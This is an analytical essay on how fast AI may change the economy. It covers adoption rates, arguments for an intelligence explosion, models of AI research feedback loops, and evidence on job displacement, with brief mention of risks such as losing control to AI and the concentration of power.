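| Methods | Researchers build more capable models | Computing costs, and a habit of crowding around popular ideas | Benchmarks |
| Products | Developers turn models into useful applications | Unreliability, costly errors, knowledge that nobody has written down | Trials with professionals |
| Early use | People try the products and learn what they are good for | Habits, and the time it takes to learn the risks | Surveys |
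| Adaptation | Firms, laws and social norms change | Regulation, and the difficulty of getting many people to change together | Economic statistics |

Their best example of the step from methods to products is the self-driving car. AlphaZero, a program made by Google DeepMind, learned to play chess better than any human in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improve through practice, and as they improve they can be given more of it. This process took more than two decades because mistakes on real roads can kill people, so developers could expand testing only cautiously.

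Epic, an American company that makes medical software, sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, by which time the doctor usually suspected an infection. Narayanan and Kapoor think such failures justify caution, and that hospitals, courts and banks will keep adopting AI slowly wherever errors are serious.

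They also claim that their argument would hold even if researchers could speed up progress in AI methods without limit. Better models would not change medical law or lead a hundred firms to adopt a common standard. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they add the example of air traffic control, which still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the harm from the delay is obvious.

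This seems right about laws and institutions but less convincing about reliability. If firms hold back because AI makes too many mistakes, an AI that makes fewer mistakes removes part of the obstacle. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that firms discover whether a system is reliable only by using it, which takes time however reliable it is. That could explain some delay, but hardly decades of it in work where mistakes do little harm.

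One of Narayanan and Kapoor's own examples also shows how quickly an obstacle can disappear. For almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, less than 1% of ChatGPT's users used one on any given day. Then, with GPT-5, OpenAI made ChatGPT choose the model automatically, and use of the thinking models rose dramatically. They take this as proof that products matter as much as models, but it also means that one company changed many people's habits by changing a default setting.

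### Could AI do the reorganising itself?

A capable AI agent, meaning a system that carries out long tasks with little supervision, might be able to reorganize the office where it is used, which an electric motor could not do for a factory. It could read company documents, write software to connect the company's old systems, test a new procedure and explain it to the staff. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a version of this argument in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected AI to become a "drop-in remote worker" that joins a company much as a new employee does. Companies already know how to take on new employees, so they would not have to reorganize first.

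This is a serious objection to the comparison with electricity, because much of what made electrification slow was skilled human work. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that much of an organisation's knowledge is unwritten, so AI would have to learn it separately in each one. But new employees face the same difficulty and usually learn enough in months. New companies can also avoid old habits, as the new factories of the 1920s did, and take customers from slower competitors.

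Agents would find it harder to get permission, since an agent can draft a new procedure for approving medicines but cannot authorise anyone to use it. Narayanan and Kapoor also report that AI often speeds up parts of a job that were not causing the delay. In legal work, for instance, lawyers on both sides can use AI to produce more documents, which makes more work for everyone without settling cases sooner. The argument from agents therefore looks strong for software and much office work, where a company can change its methods without outside approval, but it is weak for hospitals, courts and electricity grids.

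Other critics accept that AI is spreading slowly but object to calling it "normal". The LessWrong essay *AI is not normal technology* grants that benchmarks can mislead and that organisations adopt AI slowly, but argues that AI may change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology. Both claims could be true, since a slow change can still be enormous, as the shift to farming was.

### What the figures show so far

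A survey by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that 40% of American adults were using generative AI (the kind that produces text, images or code) in August 2024, less than two years after the first mass-market product. Personal computers had reached only 20% within three years. Narayanan and Kapoor object that a computer cost a lot of money while a chatbot can be free, and that most people were using AI only occasionally. It accounted for between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours, which would raise output per hour by less than 1%. A year later, Bick and his colleagues found that more than half of working-age adults used generative AI, and that its share of working hours had risen, but was still only between 5% and 6%.

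Counting users can be a misleading way to measure AI's spread. In an American Medical Association survey, most doctors said they used AI, but that included having it type up dictated notes. Only 12% asked it for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

Figures for firms require more care, because the US Census Bureau changed its question in late 2025. It used to ask whether firms used AI to produce goods or services, and the share answering yes rose from about 4% in autumn 2023 to about 10% two years later. It then asked whether they used AI in any part of the business, and about 18% said yes. Most of that jump is due to the new wording. On the new question alone, the share rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to figures cited in August 2026 in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* and the economist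 Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment*. At that rate, half of American firms would be using AI for something by about 2031, though it could be sooner because adoption often speeds up in the middle.

Large companies are further ahead in using AI, but their profits have not kept pace. McKinsey, which advises companies on AI, found in *The state of AI in 2026* that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of firms reporting any effect on earnings stayed at 37%. This fits the history of the electric motor, although earnings are an imperfect measure of productivity. If AI cuts costs across an industry, competition may force firms to pass the savings on to customers, so productivity would rise but profits would not.

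Software avoids that problem, because researchers can count what programmers produce. It is also a favourable case for AI, which writes code well and which programmers can use without a regulator's permission. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise correspondingly, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026). People still have to decide what to build, check that it works and find users.

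A 30% rise in releases is still a large gain for such a young technology, and downloads may rise later. But the gap between 180% and 30% is what we would expect if Narayanan and Kapoor are right, and it appeared in an industry where the obstacles they describe should be fairly weak. People who expect agents to do the reorganising can reply that the agents in these studies were not yet good enough to take over the rest of the job.

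AI is spreading faster than computers did, measured by how many people have tried it. There is little evidence yet that firms are reorganising around AI faster than they did around electricity or computers, but such evidence would be surprising this early. ChatGPT was released in November 2022, less than four years ago. Four years after Edison's power station opened in 1882, the productivity boom from electricity was still more than thirty years away.

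### Two predictions about human limits

Narayanan and Kapoor also made two predictions that can be checked sooner. They wrote that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They argued that so much depends on chance in these tasks that skilled people are already close to the best possible performance. Chess, by contrast, rewards fast calculation, so machines are far better at it than people.

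The evidence on persuasion weakens this reasoning more than it weakens the prediction itself. In June 2026 Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues reported that AI systems were more persuasive in conversation than expert humans, including championship debaters, and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children. Narayanan and Kapoor had objected to tests of this kind in advance because people often give to charity voluntarily. Persuading someone to donate is very different from persuading them to hand their savings to a fraudster, and the study did not test anything like fraud.

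Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters* describes how the experts kept losing even after coaching that included practice against the AI that had beaten them. They could then tie with an AI only if the researchers limited it to human speed and message length. The AI had been winning largely because it could produce more information more quickly. This is more awkward for Narayanan and Kapoor, who had claimed that human slowness is irrelevant in most tasks and had listed persuasion as one of two areas where they expected people to hold their own.

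The best-known test of AI forecasting is the Metaculus Cup, a tournament on a website where people predict public events. In summer 2025, an AI system built by Mantic, a British start-up, came eighth, ahead of most of the human entrants. Models have improved a great deal since then, so this result is better read as a minimum for what AI can do now. It does not settle whether the prediction was right, because entrants chose to take part and mostly worked alone, whereas the prediction was about trained people, particularly teams with simple software to help them. Combining many people's forecasts usually gives better results than relying on one person's, so a team is much harder to beat. A fair test would set AI against experienced teams on several hundred geopolitical questions, because luck matters a lot in a single tournament.

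Even a contest between people and AI might leave room for argument. Narayanan and Kapoor count skill with tools as a human ability, so they note in the guide that advances in AI can also improve the performance of the people competing against it. The more those people are helped by AI, the harder it becomes for AI alone to win, and the less we would learn from a human victory.

### What would prove the thesis wrong?

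Narayanan and Kapoor's broader thesis is harder to test. They say that people should not become more sympathetic to it when a new model disappoints, or more sceptical when there is a breakthrough. They call its core a "very weak claim" about how technology affects society, one that many readers find almost tautological. They admit that they are more likely to be wrong if AI systems start improving themselves. But if the thesis were only that AI must be used before it can change anything, no evidence could count against it.

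Narayanan and Kapoor expect large economic effects to take decades because they think better AI does little to speed up the later stages. This part of their argument could turn out to be false, and software should provide an early test. If agents improve a great deal over the next two or three years and software releases and downloads start to catch up with the amount of code written, AI is removing obstacles that they expected to last. If the gap stays as wide despite better agents, their case becomes much stronger.

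To match electricity's effect in the 1920s, AI would have to raise productivity growth sharply in most industries, including those that do not make AI or the chips it runs on. If that happened by the early 2030s, AI would have done in about ten years what took electricity forty, and the prediction of slow change would have failed. New benchmark records or another hundred million users would not show that this had happened.

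Those who expect rapid change should also say what evidence would count against their view. If companies could cheaply hire AI agents able to do weeks of office work unaided, and after five years productivity in lightly regulated industries had hardly changed, it would be hard to argue that the agents' limited capability had been the only obstacle.

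## Could AI compress a century of change into a decade?

Electricity spread slowly partly because people had to work out how to use it. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), philosopher William MacAskill and researcher Fin Moorhouse argue that AI could be different because it can do research itself. Both work at Forethought, an organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. They think that once AI can do almost all the intellectual work of research, a century's worth of technological progress will probably follow within ten years, unless countries agree to slow down. They expect AI to reach that point within two decades, and possibly well within one.

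Their claim is about invention, so it could be true even if firms then took years to adopt what AI had invented.

### The last century in ten years

To show what such a pace would mean, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening in the ten years after 1925. Astronauts walk on the moon in 1929. The first atomic bomb test comes about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours, they would have taken a much riskier course.

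This version speeds up people as well as technology, which is unrealistic. The real crisis lasted 13 days partly because ships had to sail and leaders had to think, and faster research would not have changed that. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore offer a second version in which technology advances as much as it did between 1925 and 2025, but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Governments would face the same inventions with a tenth of the time to think about each. MacAskill and Moorhouse claim that people would struggle to make decisions fast enough, but not that this would be worse overall than progress at the usual pace.

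### Why they expect it

People still do most of the world's research, and their total effort grows by about 4% a year. Progress depends on this growth because discoveries get harder to make. According to one estimate the paper cites, the effective number of researchers rose about 20-fold between 1930 and 2020, while technology advanced at a roughly constant rate.

The supply of AI labour grows much faster. When MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote, the computing power used in the largest training runs was growing about 4.5-fold a year, and better algorithms were cutting the computing power needed for a given result by two thirds a year. They therefore estimate that the computing power needed to run a model of a given ability falls about tenfold a year. Companies also keep buying chips, so the computing power available to run models grows about 2.5-fold a year. Together, these trends would let companies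 run about 25 times as many copies of an equally capable model each year.

They describe this as 600 times faster than the growth of human research effort, comparing a rise of 2,400% with one of 4%. Measured in doublings per year, the ratio is about 80, which is still very large.

Even growth this fast adds little to total research effort while AI does only a small share of it. If AI starts by contributing 1% as much as all human researchers, a year later it contributes about a quarter as much, and total effort has risen by a little over a quarter. After another year, AI contributes nearly six times as much as human researchers, and total effort is about seven times its starting level. From then on, total effort grows at roughly the rate of AI labour. This assumes that another copy of a model is as useful as another researcher, which the paper treats as reasonable but open to dispute.

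More effort does not produce progress in proportion, so they use a standard model from growth economics:

growth rate of technology = α × S^0.75 × A^−2.4

Here S is research effort, A is the level of technology and α is a constant. The power of 0.75 is below one because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The negative power on A means progress gets harder as technology advances. If effort grows by 4% a year, technology eventually grows at a steady 1.25% a year (0.75 × 4% ÷ 2.4). At that rate, technology becomes about 3.5 times as productive in a century.

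To fit a century of change into ten years, technology must grow ten times as fast. Research effort first has to jump about 21.5-fold, since 21.5^0.75 is roughly 10. It then has to grow by 40% a year to keep up with the rising difficulty. By the end of the decade, research effort would be about 620 times its original level, which is equivalent to roughly one doubling a year.

MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI would produce more than a century of progress in a decade even without software that improves itself. In their conservative scenario, companies stop increasing the computing power used for training. Each year, algorithms become 2.5 times as efficient and the computing power for running models doubles, so AI research effort grows fivefold. Over a decade, it grows about ten million-fold, which in their model produces more than 300 years of progress.

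This scenario is less cautious than it looks, because it assumes that algorithms keep improving quickly after training runs stop growing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) discusses evidence that most algorithmic progress so far has helped mainly very large training runs. If that pattern holds, algorithms might improve little once the runs stop growing. The computing power for running models would still rise about 1,000-fold over the decade, which is just enough for a century of progress in the simple model.

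### If part of the work cannot be hurried

The simple model also assumes that research consists only of thinking. If a share b of a project's time cannot be shortened, and AI makes the rest s times as fast, the whole project becomes 1 ÷ (b + (1 − b)/s) times as fast. However large s gets, this is never more than 1/b.

| Share of the work that stays at its old pace | Overall speed-up if the rest goes 10 times as fast | If the rest goes 100 times as fast | If the rest takes no time |
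|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 30% | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

A medicine might take ten years to develop, including six years of trials in patients. If AI did everything else instantly, development would still take six years, which is only about 1.7 times as fast. Making it ten times as fast would require fitting the trials and every other fixed delay into one year.

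MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for physical work, but their formula sets no such ceiling. Labour accounts for about 70% of research spending, so they weight thinking at 70% and equipment and physical work at 30%. More thinking can always make up for a fixed number of laboratories, but each further gain requires more of it. A tenfold acceleration then needs about 7,400 times the original effort instead of 620, and they allow for 10,000. The conservative scenario still easily meets this requirement, but growth in the computing power for running models would no longer be enough by itself.

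If 30% of every project took as long as before, a decade could hold at most 33 years of progress, however many AI researchers there were. With the same 30%, a decade could therefore bring a century of progress or only a third of that, depending on whether extra thought can replace experiments. MacAskill and Moorhouse also try a model in which more and more of the remaining work is experiments that must happen one after another. In that model, ten million times the effort speeds up progress about 13-fold, before they allow for discoveries getting harder. They concede in a footnote that with this model the case "no longer seems clear".

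AI could probably speed up some fields more than others. Mathematicians need little besides thought. Biologists and materials scientists need experiments, but AI could choose better ones, run many at once, reuse old data and sometimes substitute a simulation. Clinical trials are harder to shorten, because observing a drug's effects after five years takes five years. New power stations and advanced factories usually take one to three years to build, though Tesla built its Shanghai factory in ten months. Permits also take time, but MacAskill and Moorhouse expect competition to reduce these delays, because a country that waived its rules could outgrow the others.

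They also point out that progress is averaged across fields, so fast fields could supply a century's worth even if medicine made no progress. That may be true, but "a century of progress" would then mean something different. The century in their thought experiment included penicillin, jet aircraft, nuclear power and high-yield crops, all of which people had to test and build. A hundred years of progress in mathematics and computer science would be remarkable, but most people's lives would change much less than they did between 1925 and 2025.

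Robots could eventually relieve the physical bottleneck. In one of the paper's calculations, a $100,000 robot that works five times as many hours as an employee paid $50,000 a year pays for itself in under six months. But the paper compares the dexterity of today's general-purpose robots to that of "an extremely drunk person", and people would have to help build the first good ones. Physical research work would probably speed up some years after intellectual work.

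### How much AI research does AI already do?

AI research should be among the easiest kinds to automate, because researchers do most of it on computers and can test many results quickly. If AI cannot speed up this work, it is unlikely to speed up research in general.

METR measures AI progress by timing skilled people on a set of tasks, then finding the task length at which an AI system succeeds half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimated this "time horizon" at 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later. METR has since corrected its method, which lowered recent values by up to 20%. In May 2026 it estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but added that its current tasks cannot reliably measure longer time horizons.

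MacAskill and Moorhouse relied on an earlier METR estimate that the horizon doubled every seven months. Later estimates, including one by the UK AI Security Institute, suggest it doubles about every four. At that rate, the horizon would grow from 16 hours to a working month, about 160 hours, in a little over a year. Even then, AI would fail half the time on tasks of that length, and the tasks used to measure the horizon are tidier than real research. Researchers also have to choose which questions to pursue, work with other teams and wait days for experiments to finish.

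AI companies publish measures of their own work, which are closer to real research but harder for outsiders to check. A paper dated 28 September 2026, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, collects several of them. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. According to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), the paper cites Anthropic as reporting that the company's systems completed 26% of its AI research and development in August with people giving only general direction, up from 1% in March. Anthropic notes that its own models made these ratings.

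Under the bottleneck formula, if that 26% of the work took no time and nothing else changed, Anthropic's research would go only 1.35 times as fast. AI also helps with the other 74%, so the true figure could be higher. But the calculation helps explain how Anthropic could report such a rapid rise in automation and still find no sustained doubling of its overall pace.

OpenAI said in September that its systems regularly complete research tasks that would take its staff days. But people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026). Cunningham and colleagues report OpenAI's figure that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal coding grew 100-fold in six months. This growth is better evidence than opinion, because OpenAI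 could have used those chips for something else, though the share probably started very small.

Estimates of how much faster AI makes researchers vary widely. Anthropic's staff put their speedup at about 4 times, which Cunningham and colleagues consider very likely an overestimate, while technical workers in a METR survey reported 1.4 to 2 times. People can badly misjudge their own speedup. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers worked more slowly when they could use AI, although they thought it had made them faster.

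### Is the feedback loop strong enough?

Better AI already helps companies make better AI. An intelligence explosion needs more than that, because each improvement must lead to further improvements at least as large. Tom Cunningham, one of the economists who organised the July statement, and his colleagues ask when AI progress would keep accelerating even if companies hired nobody and bought no more chips. In their model, it would do so if three quantities multiplied together came to more than one:

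- The first is how much algorithms improve when research effort grows. Both have roughly tripled each year, so they set this at 1.
- The second is how much AI capability rises when algorithms improve. They estimate 6.5, measured in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.
- The third is how much research effort rises when capability improves by one point. Researchers have almost no direct evidence on this.

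The first two multiply to 6.5, so the third must be at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15. Each additional point of capability would have to raise research productivity by 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research 15% more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual figure by spreading the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8, which gives 9% a point. On these numbers, each 1% improvement in algorithms would eventually bring another 0.56%, then about 0.3%, and so on until the effect died away. If the true gain were only twofold, the figure would be about 4% a point.

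This is mildly reassuring, but the answer depends heavily on the return to research effort. The September paper uses studies of three areas of AI research to put that return at roughly 1.2 to 1.9, according to Dong, in *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*. If the two measures are comparable, a return of 1.9 would lower the threshold from 15% to about 8%, just below the estimate of 9%. A small change in uncertain inputs can reverse the result, so the two papers do not clearly disagree about whether a runaway loop is possible. Cunningham and colleagues also think the gain per point is rising.

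The September paper estimates that AI progress could become ten times as fast within about a year and a half, so that a year of today's progress would take about five weeks. This assumes that AI has taken over all of AI research and that returns stay high. The paper acknowledges that a shortage of hardware, diminishing returns or difficulty automating the last parts of the work could slow or prevent this. It also estimates that one leading company's chips could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers, compared with the few thousand people who now develop the most advanced models. But these AI researchers would also need chips for their experiments.

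Time may be another limit. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Toby Ord argues that growth towards infinity in a finite time is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest. He points to the time each loop takes, from better AI to better research and back to better AI. If companies still need months to train and test each new model, a better model can't improve its successor until those months have passed. Ord also describes growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite, so progress could still be extremely fast.

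Even a strong feedback loop might not produce the century of change in a decade that MacAskill and Moorhouse describe. Cunningham and colleagues think that, in the near term, AI progress is more likely to accelerate in narrow areas where a computer can check the answer, such as software, games and mathematics. An AI could become very good at improving AI algorithms without getting much better at running a factory or choosing a promising drug. Narrow progress might still spill over into other areas, for instance if AI discovered a way for models to learn from far fewer examples.

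### Problems that would arrive together

MacAskill and Moorhouse call the most important consequences of fast progress "grand challenges". One is losing control to AI systems. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that people who expect very powerful AI pay too little attention to the others.

New weapons are one example. The paper estimates that one lethal insect-sized drone for every person on Earth would fit inside a large aircraft hangar. A ruler with an automated army would no longer depend on soldiers who might refuse an order. Countries might also have to decide whether AI systems can suffer and what rights they should have. Giving every copy of an AI system a vote would hand power to whichever system copied itself fastest. Whoever first exploited resources in space could turn a brief technological lead into a permanent one. The paper also counts opportunities as challenges, since societies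 could fail to share new wealth or could ignore good advice from AI.

Some of these are much more speculative than others. Small drones already exist, while settling other star systems may never be practical. But even a few such problems would be difficult if they arrived within the same ten years, because the same ministers, judges and diplomats would have to deal with all of them.

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that some problems will arrive before AI can solve them, so it is not enough to concentrate on building very capable AI that does what people intend and then ask it to solve everything else. Someone might seize power with the help of fairly capable AI, and that person would then control the more capable systems that came later. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that some other problems can wait. They see little point in searching by hand for drugs that AI will soon find faster, and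 they would mostly leave nanotechnology until later.

Other opportunities disappear once people know who has won. The United States and China might both prefer a guaranteed 20% of the future's resources to a 20% chance of all of them. They could agree to share while neither knew which would lead, but the eventual winner would have little reason to offer the same deal. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that making such an agreement binding would be very challenging.

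Some preparation also takes years. Governments negotiate treaties slowly, politicians and chief executives usually hold their posts for years, and officials cannot make good use of AI advice that they do not trust or that their own rules forbid them to use. Even if progress were three times as fast as usual, rather than ten, a treaty that took six years to negotiate would arrive after 18 years' worth of change.

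People who prepare early may write rules for problems they do not yet understand. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that nobody in 1925 could have foreseen many of the century's main challenges, so they put much of their emphasis on improving how governments make decisions. A government in 1925 could have hired more people who understood physics, even though it was too early to write sensible rules for nuclear weapons.

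## Will displaced workers find other work, as they did before?

In 1900 about 41% of American workers had jobs on farms. By 2000 fewer than 2% did, yet unemployment was only about 4%. Machines have been displacing workers for more than two centuries, and so far most of those workers, or at least their children, have found other jobs. Economists have a fairly good explanation for this, which also helps in judging whether AI could be an exception.

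### How automation removes and creates work

*Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) treats production as a collection of tasks, such as weaving a length of cloth or checking an invoice. People do some tasks and machines do the others. Automation displaces people from some tasks, while reinstatement gives them new ones, such as repairing power looms. Automation can also help workers by lowering prices, because customers then buy more and employers need more people for the tasks that machines still can't do.

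Suppose an economy has 100 tasks, each accounting for 1% of spending, and people do 60 of them. Workers then receive 60% of national income. If machines take over ten of those tasks, the workers' share drops to 50%, and output has to rise by 20% to keep their total pay the same. If the machines are only slightly better than the people they replaced, and output rises by 5%, total pay falls by 12.5%. Suppose inventors then create ten new tasks for people while ten of the old machine tasks die out. The workers' share returns to 60%, and because output has grown, their total pay is higher than it was at the start.

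In this model, a mediocre machine can be worse for workers than an excellent one, as long as people have plenty of other tasks to move to. Self-checkout tills are a common example of a mediocre machine, because they replace cashiers without making groceries much cheaper.

Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated both effects for the United States. Between 1947 and 1987, displacement reduced the demand for labour by about 0.48% a year and reinstatement raised it by about 0.47%, so the two almost cancelled out. Over the next thirty years, displacement rose to about 0.70% a year and reinstatement fell to about 0.35%. By the end of that period, total pay was roughly a tenth lower than it would have been if the two effects had still balanced.

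New tasks have been plentiful over the long run. David Autor and colleagues found that about 60% of American workers in 2018 had job titles that did not exist in 1940. Acemoglu and Restrepo suggest that new tasks tend to appear partly because, when automation makes labour cheap, inventing uses for it becomes more profitable. But this can take decades, as it did for Lancashire's handloom weavers, and the new jobs may not go to the workers who were displaced.

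### Why AI might take the new tasks too

New tasks have gone to people because no machine could do them at first. Mechanical looms needed mechanics, and computers needed programmers. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that AI could end this pattern. A calculator took over arithmetic, but someone still had to know which sum to do and what the answer meant. AI systems can increasingly choose the calculation and interpret the result. If an AI could learn a new task as quickly and cheaply as a person, even a record number of new tasks might create no work for people.

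Horses went through something like this. Railways at first increased the demand for horses, which hauled goods to and from the stations. The economic historian Gregory Clark reports that the number of working horses in England peaked at about 3.25 million in 1901, long after railways had spread across the country. Then engines took over the remaining work, and by 1924 there were fewer than 2 million. Clark points out that there was always a wage at which those horses could have kept their jobs, but it was too low to pay for their feed.

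The economist Noah Smith argued in 2024 that people could keep well-paid jobs even if AI were better at everything, because of comparative advantage. Suppose an AI can use an hour of computing to write either twenty contracts or ten lesson plans, while a person can write one contract or two lesson plans in an hour. The AI gives up two contracts for each lesson plan it writes, while the person gives up only half a contract. If computing power is scarce, it makes sense to have the AI write contracts and pay people to write lesson plans.

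But customers will not pay a person more than the AI would cost for the same work. Suppose the AI writes ten lesson plans an hour and a person writes two. If an hour of computing costs $100, each of the AI's plans costs $10, so the person can earn at most $20 an hour. If computing costs $1 an hour, that limit falls to 20 cents. Comparative advantage means there is always something for people to do, but it did not keep Clark's horses in work, and people will be able to live on what they earn only if computing stays expensive. If the computing power needed to run a given AI keeps falling as fast as MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate, the limit on wages will fall too, unless computing becomes more expensive. Smith replies that AI may have so many valuable uses that demand keeps the price of computing high.

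Physical work might protect people from displacement for longer. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, reports that the economist William Nordhaus devised tests of whether AI was about to make human labour obsolete, and found that most were far from being met. One reason is that much of the economy is physical. An AI that replaced all human labour would have to poach eggs, cut hair and calm crying toddlers. This is a good reason to expect jobs to remain, but a weaker one to expect them to pay well. If office workers lost their jobs in large numbers, many would compete for physical jobs, as displaced spinners once crowded into weaving. Capable robots would eventually take over physical work too.

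People may also want a human to do certain work, such as sitting with them when they are ill or teaching their children. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, accept that parents will want human teachers, but doubt that anyone will pay for them. Governments fund schools partly because educated adults earn more and pay more tax, and this reason would disappear if adults earned nothing. Jobs that depend on private customers have the same problem, since people without wages can't buy many haircuts or piano lessons.

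But people, unlike horses, can own things. If a smaller share of income goes to workers, a larger share goes to the owners of machines, land and companies, and a person who owns enough stock doesn't need a job. Norway's government has invested its oil money in a fund worth over $300,000 for each Norwegian. But the richest tenth of American households own roughly nine tenths of household-owned stock, so most people would still lose unless governments spread ownership more widely or taxed the owners.

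None of these replies rules out a large fall in wages if AI and robots can do nearly everything people do at very low cost. They are much more convincing if even a modest part of the work is left to people, who could then specialise in it, and whose work could become more valuable as everything else gets cheaper.

### Why speed matters

Even if new work appears, it may come too late for the people who lost the old work. An occupation can shrink without anyone losing a job if employers stop replacing the people who retire and young people choose other work, but this is slow. If careers last forty years, about 2.5% of the original workers retire each year, so halving the occupation would probably take about 20 years.

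To halve the same occupation in five years, employers would have to cut it by about 13% a year. If it started with 100,000 people, 50,000 would have to leave, and only about 10,000 of them would be retiring. The other 40,000 would have to leave in mid-career, mostly because they had lost their jobs.

Farm work mostly declined slowly enough that much of the change came from farmers' children taking other jobs. The number of American farm workers fell from roughly 12 million to under 3 million during the twentieth century, an average of about 1.5% a year, though the decline was much faster in some decades.

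The calculation leaves out people who change occupations for reasons unrelated to technology. Because of them, an occupation can shrink by more than 2.5% a year without layoffs if other employers are hiring. But switching helps much less if many occupations shrink at the same time.

The "China shock" shows how badly mid-career job losses can go. From the 1990s, and especially after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, cheap Chinese imports put many American factories out of business. Acemoglu, Autor and three colleagues estimate that this eliminated between 2.0 and 2.4 million American jobs from 1999 to 2011. That is about 200,000 jobs a year, which should hardly have been noticeable nationally in a country where employers lay off or dismiss around 20 million people in an ordinary year.

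Competition from Chinese imports severely harmed the places most exposed to it. *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (2021), by David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson, compared places whose industries competed heavily with Chinese imports with places whose industries did not. It found that employment and incomes in the exposed places were still lower in 2019, although the growth in imports had levelled off around 2010. Import competition reduced the share of the population working in manufacturing by 1.54 percentage points. The share with any job fell by 86% as much, which means that other local work replaced few of the lost manufacturing jobs. Most people did not move away either, apart from immigrants and adults aged 25 to 39.

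AI could be harder on displaced workers than the China shock was, because it would affect many more places at once and leave fewer prosperous areas to move to. It could also be easier on them, because the office workers AI seems most likely to displace often live in large cities with many kinds of employers. Autor and his colleagues found that the China shock did the most damage in places with fewer graduates and a narrower range of industries.

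The possible scale is more worrying. About 18 million Americans do office and administrative support work. If employers halved that number in five years, around 7 million people would have to leave these jobs before retirement. That is about three times the upper estimate of jobs lost to the China shock, in less than half the time.

### What the evidence shows in 2026

Nothing like that has happened yet. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) followed firms that used the payroll company ADP continuously from January 2021 to June 2026 and together employed between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers each month. Total employment at these firms rose by about 6% between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2026. The paper sorts occupations into five groups by how susceptible their tasks are to language models, and even in the most susceptible group, employment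 rose by about 4%.

Young workers did worse. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment has fallen by about 11% since 2022 in the two most exposed groups and risen by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed groups is therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. A year earlier, the shortfall was 15%. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, which counts against the idea that exposed industries are simply in a slump.

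Employers opened this gap by hiring fewer young people. Young workers in exposed jobs became less likely to leave or lose their jobs, as did workers elsewhere. The group spans only four years of age, so almost everyone in it now was too young to be in it in 2022. Employers can therefore shrink it quickly without dismissing anyone. This is an early form of the slow adjustment in the retirement example, and it harms people who were never hired.

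The decline also depends on how people use AI. Data on the use of Anthropic's Claude show whether people in each occupation mostly hand tasks over to it or mostly work alongside it. Young people's employment fell in occupations where people mostly hand tasks over, but employment held steady or rose where people mostly work alongside it, especially for experienced workers.

Some economists think remote work is the main cause of the decline in junior hiring. One of them, David Deming, said in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) that junior hiring seemed to start falling about six months before ChatGPT's release. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that companies are less willing to hire recent graduates for jobs that people can do remotely, and that AI did not explain the rise in young graduates' unemployment. Companies may be less willing because beginners learn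 by sitting near experienced colleagues.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this and other explanations by comparing occupations that were similar in other respects. The table shows how much more young people's employment fell in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. These figures come from a slightly different sample of firms, which ADP's records cover from 2018.

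| What the comparison allows for | Gap for ages 22–25 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | 17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 |
| Remote work | 15.2 |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9.1 |
| All three | 8.0 |

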